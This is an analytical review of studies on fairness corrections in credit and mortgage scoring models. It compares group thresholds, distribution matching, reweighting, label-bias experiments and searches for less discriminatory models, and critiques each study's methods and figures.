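Kozodoi and colleagues favoured corrections made during training and warned that changing decisions after training can reduce accuracy a lot. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many such comparisons are biased against group thresholds, for two reasons. Researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal but let other methods leave a small gap. They also compare corrections built on different base models, so a correction can perform better because its underlying scores are better.

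To solve the first problem, Cruz and Hardt developed a method that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need for the random decisions that exact equality can require.

They solve the second problem by removing the fairness constraint from a corrected model, giving each group the threshold that maximises accuracy. Suppose a corrected model is 86% accurate with a 2-point gap, and an ordinary model is 88% accurate with a 10-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. If the corrected model reaches only 87% with the most accurate thresholds, its scores are probably worse than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model should then also be more accurate than the corrected model when its thresholds are set to give a 2-point gap.

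They tested this on 11,000 models, using logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting and neural networks, alone and with five corrections. Most of the data came from the US Census Bureau's annual survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment or health insurance. For each dataset, they picked the model that was most accurate without a fairness constraint and adjusted only its thresholds. Whatever the size of the gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

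The best model was always based on gradient boosting, and on three of the five survey tasks its scores came from a model trained with a fairness correction. Corrections can therefore improve a model's scores, although Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time might explain some of the improvement. One correction method, repeated reweighting under a constraint, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting.

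None of the six datasets is about credit, but part of the finding probably applies to credit too, because credit files are also tables and gradient boosting is among the most accurate methods on them. Hardt and colleagues' earlier proof also applies to any kind of data. It shows that if scores are accurate enough, the only correction they need is a separate threshold for each group.

The result is less useful to a mortgage lender for three reasons. First, a lender can't legally set thresholds by race, so Cruz and Hardt's winning method is mainly useful as a benchmark. Second, the survey records the true answer for everyone, whereas lenders don't observe outcomes for the applicants they deny. Third, the study measured accuracy and equalized odds, not profit or denial rates.

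The results for the other methods may be more relevant to a lender that can't use race in decisions. Repeated reweighting and FairGBM gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. The two methods that change the data did worse, and one of them achieved high fairness only with a large loss of accuracy. Adding groups made the task harder. In the income data, the gap at the highest accuracy was 16 points when only Black and white people were included and 38 points with four racial groups.

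### Distribution matching on US mortgages

The mortgage study by the National Fair Housing Alliance and FairPlay tested a correction that doesn't require knowing the applicant's race for each decision. Merrill and colleagues matched HMDA records for 3.2 million loans to loan-performance data from CoreLogic, a property-data company. They trained neural networks on loans from 2010 to 2014 to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 60 days behind within four years, then tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016. In every comparison, the models approved the safest five-sixths of loans, so the overall denial rate was always one-sixth.

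| Data | Network | Adverse impact ratio, uncorrected | Adverse impact ratio, corrected | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Linear | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| United States | Non-linear | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Los Angeles | Linear | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Los Angeles | Non-linear | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The headline figure of 13% for Black applicants is the relative increase from 0.75 to 0.85. If a model approved 85% of white applicants, that increase would raise the approval rate for Black applicants from about 64% to 72%. The model would then meet the four-fifths rule, which the uncorrected networks failed.

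Merrill and colleagues rounded every score to the nearest 0.05, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A ratio reported as 0.75 could be anything from 0.725 to 0.775, which means the true improvement in the non-linear network could be as small as 6% or as large as 21%. The improvement in the national linear network could be close to zero.

Rounding also makes the claim of "no loss of accuracy" hard to verify. Two models with a reported AUC of 0.80 could differ by almost 0.05, which is larger than the average difference between logistic regression and CatBoost in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues. However, the study reports that many corrected networks matched the uncorrected ones to two decimal places. If so, any loss was small, and the correction moved the frontier among the networks tested.

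The reported results are probably too favorable because of how the researchers chose the best models. They trained 100 versions of each network, chose the best by their scores on the 2015–2016 loans, and reported performance on those same loans. Some versions will do well on any set of loans by luck. This applies to the uncorrected networks too, but their scores were all similar, so luck could raise their results less. Choosing models on half of the 2015–2016 loans and reporting performance on the other half would avoid the problem.

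In the corrected non-linear network, the estimated share of the output due to the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio fell from 78% to 65%. The share due to whether the loan came through a wholesale channel rose from 1% to 6%, and the share due to the number of homes in the property rose from under 1% to 4%. One explanation is that the original network gave these last two inputs too little weight in predicting default for some borrowers. Another is that they are proxies for race, and the corrected network uses them to raise approvals for groups that the correction favours. Merrill and colleagues describe the corrected models as small variations on the originals, but they don't test which explanation is right.

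The study also tested networks trained to set interest rates. Nationally, the difference between groups' average rates fell after correction from 0.30 to 0.20 standard deviations with a linear network and from 0.45 to 0.35 with a non-linear one. In Los Angeles, it fell from 0.55 to 0.40 with a linear network and didn't change with a non-linear one. These models lacked the market interest rate at the time of each loan, so they are a poor guide to real pricing. The study also overstates the improvements by dividing each reduction by the new value instead of the original. For example, it reports the fall from 0.30 to 0.20 as 50% rather than 33%.

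All the loans in the data had already been granted, so even the sixth of borrowers counted as "denied" had been approved by a real lender. The study doesn't cover applicants whom lenders turned away. About one in 12 HMDA records appears more than once because the matching was imperfect. FairPlay's staff built the models and the Alliance's staff reviewed them, so an independent replication with unrounded scores would be especially valuable.

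A simpler change to the training objective adds the loss of the worst-served group to the ordinary log loss of a logistic regression. On HMDA decisions, one version kept accuracy high but improved fairness only slightly, while another improved fairness substantially, usually with a steep drop in accuracy. Accuracy here probably means agreement with past lenders' decisions, so some of that drop might reflect better ones.

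### Neutralising one input

Hurlin and colleagues tested the least disruptive correction, which gives every applicant the same value for one input. They looked for gaps between men and women, first in the German Credit dataset and then among Taiwanese credit card customers.

In the German data, one decision tree failed a statistical test for equal approval rates. It passed when every applicant was treated as having no telephone registered, and its AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. It also passed when every loan was treated as having the same purpose, which reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 9%, but this saving was an exception. Across 12 such changes, the average cost rose by 11.5% to 14.5%, depending on how expensive a default was.

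Removing the input and retraining often worked less well. The tree still failed the test when retrained without credit history, loan purpose or savings, probably because it used other inputs that carried similar information. Removing the status of the applicant's bank account reduced accuracy sharply, to an AUC of 0.673.

These German results are weak evidence. Hurlin and colleagues tested the models on the same loans they had trained them on. Cruz and Hardt avoided the dataset because it is small, dates from 1973 to 1975 and is coded so that applicants' sex can't be recovered accurately. Passing the test also doesn't show that the gap is small. With 310 women and 690 men, and approval rates of around 75%, a model with a 5-point gap would usually pass.

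The Taiwanese data are better, with 8,575 customers held out for testing. XGBoost failed the test of equal approval rates. Holding the amount of a previous payment constant let it pass and lowered its AUC from 0.770 to 0.767. But with a sample this large, the original failure would correspond to a gap in approval rates of only about 2 percentage points. It is unclear whether the method could substantially reduce the gaps of 10 points or more in mortgage data, where many inputs contribute.

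### Model family or correction

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, varied both the model family and the correction on the same borrowers, so the two effects could be compared. Working at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia with credit bureau records, they trained a logistic regression with binned inputs and an XGBoost model to predict whether someone would fall 90 days behind on any debt within two years. Unlike Albanesi and Vamossy, they left out people already in default.

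Meursault and colleagues compared people in lower-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. With a single threshold, XGBoost approved 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income areas and 91% of those elsewhere. The correction relaxed the threshold for lower-income areas until these two rates were equal. To measure the cost, they assumed that one default cancels the profit from four good loans, and scaled profits so that the highest any model achieved was 1,000.

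| Model | Thresholds | Gap in wrongful denials | Simulated profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Single | 7 points | Just under 990 |
| XGBoost | Single | About 6 points | 1,000 |
| XGBoost | Separate | 0 | Just under 995 |

Switching to XGBoost raised profit by about 1% but barely changed the gap in wrongful denials. Using separate thresholds for each group then closed the gap and reduced profit by about 0.6%. A lender that made both changes would earn more than before and have no gap. However, the extra profit comes from the better model, and the lender could keep more of it by leaving the gap in place.

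The correction also harms some borrowers. Among people in lower-income areas, the share who were approved and would repay rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who were approved and would default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. These figures imply that about 16% of the newly approved people would default, which is below the break-even risk of 20%, so approving them should have raised profit instead of lowering it. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong, though lowering the bar for approval would increase both good and bad loans in any case.

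Other studies fit the same pattern, in which the model family mostly determines accuracy and the correction mostly determines the gap. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, no method based on logistic regression came close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. In the mortgage study, the linear and non-linear networks had the same rounded scores before correction, and distribution matching improved both. It helped the non-linear network more than the linear one in the national data but not in the Los Angeles data, so corrections may work better on flexible models, but not always.

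Settings within a model family can also affect fairness and accuracy. Hurlin and colleagues had another decision tree that passed nearly all their fairness tests and had an AUC of 0.887, higher than that of the tree they corrected. The two trees differed only in the range of settings the researchers searched. Both AUCs come from training data, so the higher one may partly reflect overfitting, but a lender should still try other settings before applying a correction.

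### Whether the gains last

A correction tuned on past loans may stop working as borrowers and the economy change. In the best test of this, Meursault and colleagues set thresholds on two years of data, waited two years for the outcomes, and applied the thresholds to the next two years. They repeated this eight times, covering 2004 to 2019. Across all the later periods combined, the gap in wrongful denials was close to zero.

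This is encouraging, especially because the period includes the 2008 financial crisis, when both models became less accurate. But the combined figure could hide changes over time. It would also be about zero if the thresholds left a 3-point gap against lower-income areas in half the periods and a 3-point gap in their favour in the other half.

The mortgage study also tested its models on later loans than it used for training, but the researchers chose the models using those same test loans. Moldovan split the Romanian loans at random, and Cruz and Hardt's survey data came from a single year, so neither test shows how long an improvement lasts. A lender would need to check regularly for gaps between groups, because even a stable model can produce a new gap when the mix of applicants changes.

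### The tests side by side

The last column compares each corrected model with the best uncorrected model in the same test.

| Correction | Base family | Change in gap | Change in accuracy or profit | Did the frontier move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing (Moldovan) | Logistic regression | Approval gap by age from 59.1 to 12.7 points | Balanced accuracy down 1.2 points | No, but the trade-off was cheap |
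| Reject option (Moldovan) | Logistic regression | From 59.1 to 1.0 points | Balanced accuracy down 6.2 points | No |
| Adversarial training (Moldovan) | Neural network | From 59.1 to 12.8 points | Balanced accuracy down 13.1 points, total profit up about 24% | Unclear, since it approved far more people |
| Group thresholds (Cruz and Hardt) | Gradient boosting | Any chosen gap in error rates | At least as accurate as every other method tested | No, but no other method beat it (not credit data) |
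| Neighbourhood thresholds (Meursault and colleagues) | Gradient boosting | Wrongful-denial gap from about 6 points to 0 | Simulated profit down 0.6% | No, though it beat uncorrected logistic regression |
| Distribution matching (Merrill and colleagues) | Linear network | Adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.80 (US) and 0.65 to 0.75 (Los Angeles) | AUC the same after rounding | Probably in Los Angeles, uncertain nationally |
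| Distribution matching (Merrill and colleagues) | Non-linear network | From 0.75 to 0.85 (US) and 0.65 to 0.75 (Los Angeles) | AUC the same after rounding | Probably |
| Adding the worst-served group's loss, mild version | Logistic regression | Slightly smaller | Accuracy stayed high | Unclear |
| Adding the worst-served group's loss, strong version | Logistic regression | Much smaller | Usually a steep fall in accuracy | No |
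| Neutralising one input (Hurlin and colleagues, Germany) | Single decision tree | Gender gap no longer statistically significant | AUC from 0.839 to 0.833 | No, since a better-tuned tree also passed |
| Neutralising one input (Hurlin and colleagues, Taiwan) | Gradient boosting | Gender gap no longer statistically significant | AUC from 0.770 to 0.767 | No |

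## When the past decisions were themselves biased

A fairness correction can appear to reduce a model's accuracy when it is tested on past approval decisions, because the corrected model no longer copies the lenders' mistakes. Suppose lenders decided on 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, they denied the 100 people who should have been denied. In group B, they denied 200 such people and another 100 who deserved a loan. One model copies these decisions exactly. A fairer model also gets group A right, but in group B it denies 170 of the 200 people who should have been denied and 30 of the 100 who were wrongly denied.

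| | Copying model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with past decisions | 100% | 95% |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 97% |
| Denial-rate gap | 20 points | 10 points |

A lender sees only the first and last rows, so it would conclude that halving the gap lowered accuracy by 5 points. If the 100 extra denials had been justified, that loss would be real, but those two rows would not change, so the lender can't distinguish the two cases from decision data alone.

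In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used a simulation based on the COMPAS data to compare classifiers that differed only in how strongly they enforced fairness. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against biased labels, but more accurate when measured against the unbiased labels. The simulation assumed that the unbiased labels had no relation to the protected trait, and Wick and colleagues warn that their conclusion may not apply where this assumption is false. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false, because researchers measure both on data they assume to be biased. That claim goes too far for lending, where groups can differ in how often they repay even if every label is right.

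Few real datasets have both a biased label and a less biased one for the same people. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one with 856 students, where the biased label is people's guesses about a student's school results and the less biased label is the actual results. A mortgage dataset of this kind would need to show whether denied applicants would have repaid, so researchers usually add a known bias to the data instead.

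### Adding a known bias to real decisions

Tenev did this with the 2,067,993 home-purchase applications from 2018 described earlier. The inputs included the credit score, debt-to-income ratio, combined loan-to-value ratio, income, property value, state and county. Hispanic and Latino applicants made up 7.2% of the sample. Tenev switched some of their approvals to denials at random until their denial rate doubled, from 9.5% to about 19%, which changed roughly 14,000 decisions. Each method then learned from the biased decisions, and Tenev checked how well it recovered the original ones on a held-out fifth of the applications. (The experiment treats the original decisions as the target without claiming that they were fair.)

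The simplest method leaves ethnicity out of an XGBoost model. Another is FairXGBoost, which penalises the association between predictions and ethnicity. The other two methods train XGBoost with ethnicity as an input and then remove its influence. Let $p(x,g)$ be the predicted denial risk for application $x$ if it came from group $g$, and let $s_g$ be that group's share of all applicants. Averaging over groups and taking the more favourable group's prediction give

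$$p_{\text{avg}}(x) = \sum_g s_g\,p(x,g), \qquad p_{\text{fav}}(x) = \min_g\,p(x,g).$$

Say the model gives an application a 16% denial risk if the applicant is Hispanic and 6% if not. The weighted average is 0.072 × 16% + 0.928 × 6%, or 6.7%, and the more favourable prediction is 6%. Using either figure regardless of ethnicity gives two people with otherwise identical files the same estimate.

Leaving ethnicity out also gives them equal estimates, but usually worse ones. If 60% of the people who submit such files are Hispanic, a model without ethnicity picks up the bias through the other inputs and estimates a risk of 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 6%, or 12%.

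For the denial rates below, Tenev set each model's threshold so that it denied about 7.2% of all applicants, the overall rate in the biased data.

| | Denied, Hispanic | Denied, others | AUC, biased decisions | AUC, original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity as an input | – | – | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| Ethnicity left out | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| FairXGBoost | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.688 | 0.704 |
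| Average over groups | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| More favourable group | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.77 | 0.785 |
| Biased decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% | – | – |
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | – | – |

Leaving ethnicity out removed little of the bias. Averaging the predictions or taking the more favourable one removed more, but both methods still denied Hispanic applicants at well above the original rate. This is partly because every model had to deny 7.2% of applicants, while lenders had originally denied 6.5%.

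The models rank differently in the two AUC columns. The model that uses ethnicity has the highest AUC against the biased decisions, and averaging lowers that AUC by 0.028 but raises the AUC against the original decisions by 0.005. A lender with only the biased records would have rejected averaging, even though it made the model slightly better.

The size of the distortion is predictable. About half of the Hispanic denials in the biased data are approvals that were changed to denials at random. No model can rank these better than chance. A model with an AUC of 0.765 among Hispanic applicants on the original decisions should therefore score about halfway between 0.765 and 0.5 on the biased ones, or 0.63. The model without ethnicity scored 0.626.

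Some fairness measures withstand this kind of bias better than accuracy does. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that equal approval rates and equal opportunity can remain reliable constraints when the labels are biased against the disadvantaged group. Approval rates don't depend on the labels. Equal opportunity compares wrongful-denial rates, which do, but if lenders unfairly denied deserving applicants at random, those they approved are still a representative sample of all deserving applicants. The paper also finds cases where a fair algorithm increases a firm's expected utility, because the constraint undoes some of the bias.

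FairXGBoost came closest to the original denial rates but had by far the lowest AUC, even when measured against the original decisions. It denied the fewest Hispanic applicants whom lenders had originally approved. But it also denied the fewest of the applicants whom lenders had originally denied, and it denied more of the originally approved non-Hispanic applicants than any other method. A model can therefore produce denial rates that look equal while choosing poorly whom to deny.

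These results may not hold for FairXGBoost in general, because Tenev tested only one penalty setting, 0.2, and reused tree settings chosen for the uncorrected model. A smaller penalty might have kept more accuracy. Tenev also gives no confidence intervals. With about 27,000 original denials in the test data, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.002, so the 0.001 difference between averaging and leaving ethnicity out could easily be chance, but FairXGBoost's deficit of 0.08 is far too large for that.

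The AUC is also a poor measure of harm to a small group. Averaging and leaving ethnicity out have almost the same AUC, but one denies 13.5% of Hispanic applicants and the other 17.3%.

Averaging the predictions and taking the more favourable one performed alike because the bias was so strong. For 97% of Hispanic applicants, the more favourable prediction was the non-Hispanic one, which also dominates the average. The methods would differ more if some weaknesses in an application counted less against Hispanic applicants than against others. In the original data, for example, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 80%, compared with 80% of others with such ratios. When Tenev trained on the original decisions, the Hispanic prediction was the more favourable one for 18% of Hispanic applicants.

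### Bias by neighbourhood

Lenders can also discriminate by avoiding places where a group lives. In a second experiment, Tenev switched approvals to denials in the census tracts with the highest Hispanic shares, until the number of switched decisions matched the first experiment. Some of the affected applicants weren't Hispanic. The models' inputs included each property's county but not its tract.

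Leaving ethnicity out again failed because the county revealed enough about the tract. Taking the more favourable prediction did much worse than before, reproducing about two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of those of other applicants. FairXGBoost again denied few people whom lenders had originally approved and was the worst at finding those they had denied.

Using the more favourable prediction fails here because the bias affects everyone in the neighbourhood. If the model gives applicants in a county a denial risk of 31% when they are Hispanic and 30% when they are not, the lower risk is still 30%. Averaging did well because Tenev averaged over counties as well as ethnicity, so each applicant got the estimate for a typical location.

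The comparison is uneven because only averaging adjusted for county, so its success is mainly evidence for neutralising location. Extending the other method in the same way wouldn't work, because nearly every applicant would look safe if scored as living in the most favourable county. Averaging over location prevents the model from using county to assess real risk, and it requires the modeller to suspect location in the first place.

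Other methods depend on similar guesses about the bias. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that a biased decision-maker who otherwise aims to be accurate has altered the true labels. They show that training on the altered labels with suitable weights is then equivalent to training on the true ones. Tenev points out that their approach assumes a particular form of bias, and a lender can't tell from its decisions alone whether its own bias has that form.

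### Rebuilding the data as a fair world

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) try to reconstruct the data that would exist if race had no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. The groups would then have equal approval rates, so the usual fairness measures would no longer conflict, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies.

They used 83,808 applications from Wisconsin in 2022, 5.2% of them from Black applicants and the rest from white applicants. The inputs were the loan amount, whether the loan was for a purchase, whether the debt ratio was high, and the applicant's age and sex. Two methods, fairadapt and warping, rewrote the data by rank, much like the input repair described earlier. Both methods changed only Black applicants' values, replacing each with the value at the same rank among comparable white applicants.

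Unlike that repair, these methods also rewrite the decision label. Lenders had approved 48.6% of Black applicants and 67.9% of white applicants. Rewriting the labels raised the approval rate for Black applicants to 67.7% or 67.9%, depending on the method. A net total of about 840 of the roughly 4,400 Black applicants changed from denied to approved.

To test the result, Leininger and colleagues trained XGBoost models on the real decisions, with increasing penalties on the difference between the groups' average predictions. As the penalty grew, the AUC fell slightly on the real test data but rose on the rewritten test data. They then trained ordinary models on the rewritten data and got AUCs of 0.712 and 0.713, compared with 0.716 on the original data. The gap in predicted approvals shrank from about 19 points to about 1.

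The rise in AUC is close to guaranteed. The rewritten labels have almost no relation to race, so a model that gives Black applicants lower estimates will tend to match them less well. The rise confirms that the rewriting worked as designed, but not that the rewritten decisions are the ones lenders should have made. The three similar AUCs also don't show that fairness was achieved with almost no loss of accuracy, since each model was scored against a different set of labels.

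The fair world is a sensible target only if its assumptions are sound. Researchers have to know which variables affect which others, and no unmeasured factor may influence several of them. They also have to regard every effect of race on the outcome as unjust, including effects that pass through debt. If a Black applicant has more debt because of past discrimination, the method removes that debt from the data, but the borrower still has to pay it. A lender that approved loans on this basis could face more defaults, which wouldn't show up in the decision labels. Leininger and colleagues note that other researchers allow some effects of race to remain, and that an incorrect causal diagram makes the method less effective.

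These assumptions are harder to defend here because the data contain no credit scores and record the debt ratio only as high or not high. A lender would also need to know each new applicant's race, as with the input repair.

### A study in which fairness seemed to hurt everyone

Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), of McGill University, reached the opposite conclusion in *AI and Housing Discrimination*. They trained a logistic regression on public HMDA records from 2019 and reported that the model amplified the bias in lenders' decisions. They then applied repeated reweighting under a constraint and concluded that making the model fairer left Black applicants, white applicants and lenders all worse off.

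The claim that the model amplified bias is based on the adverse impact ratio, which fell from 0.46 in the data to 0.33 in the model's predictions. But the model approved fewer applicants than the lenders did in every group, and when approval rates are low, the ratio can fall without the gap widening. On the main test set of 572,326 applications, the approval gap between Black and other applicants was 21.7 percentage points in the lenders' decisions and 17.4 in the model's. Lenders had denied 62% of the applications in these data, so a model that predicts the more likely decision will deny most borderline applications. Comparing the model with the lenders at equal approval rates would show whether it added any bias beyond the effect of its lower approval rates.

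That 62% denial rate is more than twice the rates that García and Garriga found for home purchases and refinancing, so the McGill data probably omit or misclassify many approvals. The study also gives white applicants a 57% chance of approval, but that figure is approvals divided by denials. Dividing approvals by all applications gives 36%.

Zou and Khern-am-nuai matched applicants with similar records and attribute the racial gap in lenders' decisions to race itself. The public file has no credit scores, so the matched applicants may still differ in credit history.

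The correction nearly closed the model's approval gap:

| | Before correction | After correction | Actual lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 | 7,895 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 | 209,529 |
| Approved by the model, denied by lenders | 4,551 | 21,039 | – |
| Agreement with lenders, Black applicants | 92.6% | 77.9% | – |
| Average approved loan, Black applicants | $258,250 | $163,820 | $221,750 |

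The correction raises total lending to Black applicants by 68%, from $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion (approvals multiplied by the average loan). The study argues that these applicants lose because their average approved loan shrinks by more than a third. But the model only approves or denies the amount requested, so nobody's loan gets smaller. The average falls because the correction mostly adds people who asked for small loans. Total lending to other applicants falls by 1.6%, although more of them get a loan.

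The lender's loss is harder to judge because the study has no data on repayment. It still counts the 16,488 additional approvals that contradict past lenders' decisions as costly mistakes. Its accuracy figures imply that lenders had denied about 7,200 of the 12,494 Black applicants whom the corrected model approved. If loans break even at an 18% default risk, as in Hardt and colleagues' case study, the lender would lose money on this group unless at least 82% of them repaid.

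Khern-am-nuai has since revised the conclusion. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that error rates are a bad measure of the cost of fairness when the errors themselves are measured with bias, and that lenders therefore shouldn't worry about the loss of accuracy. The first point is sound and undermines the original study's estimate of the lender's cost. But the second doesn't follow, because a biased measure leaves the true cost unknown, and the corrected model could still be approving many people who can't repay.

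### How biased the decisions are

The study of repeat applicants by Elzayn and colleagues, described earlier, provides some of the missing evidence. In its 2025 version, among people who got a loan and repaid it, Black borrowers were 6 percentage points less likely than white borrowers to have had every application approved, compared with 17.4 points in the earlier version. The smaller gap still suggests some bias in the labels that a correction could usefully remove.

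But the study's default rates for borrowers near the cutoff still suggest the opposite. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that default models may underestimate Black applicants' risk, that lenders or public programmes may be trying to approve more minority borrowers, or that lenders weigh things other than default. If lenders wrongly deny some applicants and wrongly approve others, a correction that only raises minority approvals will reverse some unfair denials but also add loans that fail. Both changes would reduce the corrected model's agreement with past decisions.

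## Choosing among models of similar accuracy, and what the law asks

A lender can sometimes narrow a gap between groups without any fairness correction by training many ordinary models and, among the most accurate, keeping the one with the smallest gap. This can work because many models reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data but make their mistakes on different people, a phenomenon called model multiplicity.

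In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, retraining might produce a second model like this:

| | First model, A | First model, B | Second model, A | Second model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but the model denies | 45 | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| Would default, and the model denies | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Denial rate | 10.5% | 20% | 12.5% | 18% |
| Wrongful-denial rate | 5% | 10% | 7.2% | 7.5% |

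Both models are 87.75% accurate, and each denies 305 people, 180 of whom would have defaulted, so a lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either. The second model cuts the denial-rate gap between the groups from 9.5 percentage points to 5.5 by moving 20 wrongful denials from group B to group A, so some applicants in A are denied loans they would have received under the first model.

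### How much models vary

Training involves random choices, such as which loans go into the training set, so running the same method twice usually gives two different models. To measure this effect, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on three datasets, including New York mortgage applications from 2017. The gap in approval rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20% between the fairest and least fair models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The main exception was random forest on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

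A real lender would probably see less variation. Each experiment used only 3,000 records, so a model depended heavily on which of them it was trained on.

In principle, a lender could go much further than random retraining. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when a difference in default rates makes a denial-rate gap unavoidable. A perfect model in the example denies 100 people in A and 200 in B. Closing that gap takes at least 100 mistakes, either denying 100 good applicants in A or approving 100 bad ones in B, which leaves accuracy at 95%. If $s$ is the smaller group's share of applicants and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the default rates, a model with no gap can have an accuracy of up to

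$$1 - s\,|d_A - d_B|.$$

A lender whose model is 87.75% accurate therefore can't attribute its gap to default rates alone. But the formula doesn't prove that a fairer model can be built, because it assumes the lender knows exactly who will repay.

### Running a search

The lender first decides how to measure performance and the gap, and how much performance it is willing to lose. It then trains candidate models that differ in their inputs, settings, random seed or, as Samad and colleagues propose, model family. It discards those that lose more performance than it allowed and keeps the one with the smallest gap on a second set of applications. Finally, it measures that model on a third set that it did not use to make the choice.

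*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in fair lending, found that lenders' searches for fairer models vary widely. A few participants described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that other lenders accept any model within the current one's margin of error, or any that beats an older version of their system.

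If performance means accuracy, even a small tolerance can be too loose. In the example, approving everyone is 85% accurate and leaves no gap, so any search with a three-point tolerance would select it. In Fuster and colleagues' mortgage data, where about 0.7% of loans defaulted, approving everyone would fall within even a one-point tolerance. A lender can avoid this by limiting each kind of mistake separately.

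A fixed tolerance also doesn't account for how much the gap shrinks. *Algorithmic UDAP* compares it with an exchange rate, which requires the gap to shrink by a set amount, between one and four points, for each point of accuracy lost. Suppose the current model is 88% accurate with a 10-point gap. A model with 86.5% accuracy and a 9.5-point gap passes a two-point tolerance but fails every exchange rate in that range. A model with 84% accuracy and no gap fails the tolerance but passes exchange rates up to 2.5, because it cuts the gap by 2.5 points for each point of accuracy lost.

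Gillis, Stacy and colleagues ran a model search on HMDA data from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. They trained logistic regressions, random forests, single decision trees, XGBoost models and support vector machines (which look for the widest margin between approvals and denials), with and without fairness corrections. After dropping the less accurate models, they had between 250 and 464 models for each of three datasets. One mortgage model was more accurate than their starting model and had a smaller gap between white and non-white applicants. Others met the accuracy tolerance but none of the exchange rates, or met an exchange rate but not the tolerance.

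This is weak evidence of how often a search succeeds. The researchers deliberately chose a starting mortgage model that was off the frontier, so a better one was certain to exist, and they don't state how much smaller the better model's gap was. They also selected and evaluated the models on the same held-out applications. Some models apparently used the interest rate as an input, which would reveal many decisions because HMDA data include no rate for denied applications.

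They do give figures for the other two datasets, neither of which concerns mortgages. In predicting income, one alternative reduced the racial gap by only 0.75 points and lowered accuracy by up to 1 point. In German Credit, the starting model had a gap of 10 to 15 points between men and women, and nearly eliminating it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

### Why the gap is larger on new applicants

A search favours models that are lucky as well as models that are fair. Each measured gap is the true gap plus some noise from the particular applicants in the data, and the model with the smallest measured gap usually has noise in its favour. If true gaps vary between models with variance $V$, the noise has variance $N$ and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gap of a model with measured gap $\hat g$ is

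$$\bar g - \frac{V}{V+N}\,(\bar g - \hat g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gap of all the candidates. Say a lender trains 100 models with an average gap of 9.5 points, and both the true gaps and the noise have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best model will typically show a gap of about 6 points, but on new applicants it will average about 7.7. Half of the apparent improvement disappears.

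Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the reduction in the gap remains on new data. They trained 100 models on random resamples of the training data (or with new random seeds), picked the one with the smallest gap on a second dataset, and tested it on a third. The table shows how the chosen model differed from the average of the 100 when predicting income. Utility is the share of qualified people selected, minus a penalty for selecting unqualified ones.

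| Model | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |

On the small German Credit dataset, no reduction was statistically significant. The search found the model with the smallest gap on new data less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for picking one of the 100 models at random. Even on the much larger income dataset, most searches with random forests missed the fairest model. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against penalising a company for rejecting a model that later turns out to be fairer.

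A lender also needs to know when to stop. Hays and colleagues offer a rule that multiplies the smallest gap found so far by an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats it. After $t$ models, with 95% confidence, that limit is

$$1-\left(\frac{t-1}{0.05}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}.$$

The limit is 11% after 61 models and 1% after 1,001. If the smallest gap so far is 6 points, one more model would reduce it by at most 0.67 points on average after 61 models, and by at most 0.06 points after 1,001. The lender can show a court this calculation as evidence that it searched enough. In the experiments, the actual gain per model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models.

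Computing costs are a weak reason to stop earlier, at least with small datasets, since renting machines to train all four million models would have cost about $165. But the rule covers only more retraining of the same kind, not what different inputs or another model family might achieve.

### Certifying that no better model exists

Random retraining can't prove that no fairer model exists. Laufer and colleagues showed that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also showed that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it likes.

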